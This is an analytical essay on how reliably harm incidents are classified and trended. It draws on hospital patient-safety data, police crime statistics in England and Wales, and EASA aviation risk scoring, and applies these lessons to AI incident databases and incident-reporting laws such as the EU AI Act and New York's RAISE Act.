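After the Institute of Medicine's report on deaths from medical errors, US hospitals made extensive efforts to become safer. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan, Parry, Bones and colleagues, 2010) examined whether these efforts had worked, using 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007. Two teams of nurses, one from inside the hospitals and one from outside, searched patients' records for signs of harm, and two doctors independently evaluated each suspected case.

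The nurses reviewed the records in random order, which protected the comparison between years from gradual changes in their standards, even though their individual judgements were imperfect.

The internal reviewers found 25.1 harms per 100 admissions and no significant change over time. They estimated that the rate fell 1% a year, with a 95% interval from a 6% fall to a 4% rise. Over five years, that interval runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 22%. Any improvement was therefore too small or too uncertain for the study to detect, which doesn't show that safety stayed the same.

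The trend also depended on the reviewers. For preventable harms, the internal reviewers found no significant change, while the external reviewers found a fall of 8% a year (p = 0.06). That would add up to about a third over five years, which would be a major success if it were real. Anyone claiming that safety programmes had failed would first have to rule out such a fall.

AHRQ PSNet (2010) suggested in its summary of the study that hospital patients might be no safer than ten years earlier. That is a reasonable warning, although the data covered only six years. Landrigan and colleagues called for hospitals to routinely use proven safety measures and keep monitoring harm. The trend was too uncertain to show whether earlier efforts had worked, but a rate of 25 harms per 100 admissions justified more safety work.

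### How police crime figures lost their quality mark

England and Wales measure crime mainly through police records and a household survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority removed the "National Statistics" quality mark from the police figures.

The two measures had already been diverging, and the Authority's chair, Andrew Dilnot, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee that earlier reviews had raised concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. Full Fact reported in *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) that serving and former officers had told MPs some forces routinely manipulated the figures, for example by downgrading offences to less serious ones.

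Inspectors later measured what share of reported crimes the police recorded, and the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed their results in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). In 2014, police recorded 80.5% of the crimes that people reported to them. By the inspections of 2021–22, they recorded 92.4%. Such a change in sensitivity can create a trend by itself. If people had reported the same number of crimes in both periods, police would have recorded about 15% more in the second.

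Ashmore's *Police recorded crime rises 13%* reported that recorded crime rose from 4.6 million incidents in the year to June 2016 to 5.2 million a year later, while the survey suggested that crime was falling. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes both measures, said better recording explained some of the rise. It probably didn't explain all of it, because a 13% rise in one year would have required nearly all the improvement in recording that police made between 2014 and 2021–22.

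National figures also hid local drift in the other direction. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of reported crimes in an earlier inspection but only 85.6% in 2021–22. That drop alone would have cut its recorded crime by about 10%, even if reported crime had not changed. Counting rules changed in 2023, so inspections since then can't be compared with earlier ones.

Better recording alone has not been enough to restore the quality mark to police crime figures. Pullinger's letter to Dilnot, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2015), refers to 16 requirements. The Office for Statistics Regulation's overall condition is that the data and audits be good enough to meet users' needs, and it gives no minimum accuracy. More than twelve years after the downgrade, the figures still don't have accredited status, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales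 QMI* (2026).

Homicide is the exception, because in 2016 the regulator restored accreditation to statistics based on the Homicide Index, a separate database that the Home Office keeps revising with information from police and courts. Among other crimes, the ONS recommends police records for robbery and knife crime, and the survey for burglary, theft and violence overall.

This approach would suit AI harm data well. A database could be good enough to show a trend in deaths but not in psychological harm, and its publishers could say so for each category. However, most AI harms have no equivalent of the crime survey, which would help show whether trends in recorded incidents reflect what people experience.

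### What can AI databases learn from aviation?

European aviation authorities make severity easier to judge by linking it to checkable facts. Under EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, assessors judge what kind of accident an event could most likely have become, such as a collision on a runway, and how many people could have died. The possible death toll depends largely on the aircraft's size and whether it was near a populated area. A near-collision on a runway involving an airliner with more than 100 potential passengers gets an X, the highest severity score, even if nobody was hurt.

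Two assessors should rarely disagree about the number of seats, but they could disagree about how close the event came to disaster, which the scheme scores separately. For that score, it lists eight safety barriers, from the design of the aircraft to a last-second recovery, and gives each a weight. Assessors add up the weights of the barrier that stopped the accident and any later ones that would still have worked. They also record whether they know or only assume that each later barrier would have worked.

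Suppose a warning system prevented the collision on the runway. If an assessor assumes that both a late recovery and the remaining protections would have worked, the weights are 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the event scores X3, an "elevated" risk. If another assumes that neither would have worked, the weight is 3 and the event scores X2, a "high" risk. When the scheme converts these scores into numbers for statistical analysis, X2 counts ten times as much as X3, so a disagreement about assumptions could still distort a trend in total risk.

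AI databases could likewise use observable facts and separate what is known from what is assumed. Annotators could record deaths, injuries, financial losses and the number of people exposed before they give an overall severity score. Analysts could then check whether a trend also appears when they use only known facts. This would help most with physical and financial harm, and much less with insulting or biased replies, because counting the people who saw a reply doesn't show how much it hurt them.

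### Do incident-reporting laws require reliable labels?

New laws should produce better evidence about some AI incidents, but none of the main laws appears to set a minimum reliability for classifying incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, these reports went to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them. The Act also requires companies to monitor products after release, but neither the Act nor its code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data.

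California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) reported that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of the most powerful models and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

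In New York, the company that built the model will be the first to label an incident. The text published by the New York State Senate gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Two companies could interpret "reasonable belief" differently, and one company's lawyers could become more cautious from one year to the next.

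Parts of the law's definitions resemble the aviation scheme. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These thresholds leave little room for disagreement about what happened, but the cause will be harder to classify. Under the New York State Senate's text, harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count if the model did not "materially contribute" to it.

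Outsiders will have little chance to check the answers, because the incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. From January 2028, the state will give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Totals like these can't be relabelled if the standard changes, and they may be too small to show a trend. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, twelve reports over two years would split at least as unevenly as four and eight about 39% of the time.

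Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents. They also warn that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend cheaper reporting and strong rules on conflicts of interest. New York could start before there is an international standard. Two state reviewers could classify each report before discussing it, and the yearly report could include how often they agreed and whether the classification rules had changed. If the state also kept the original reports, later reviewers could classify old and new incidents together.
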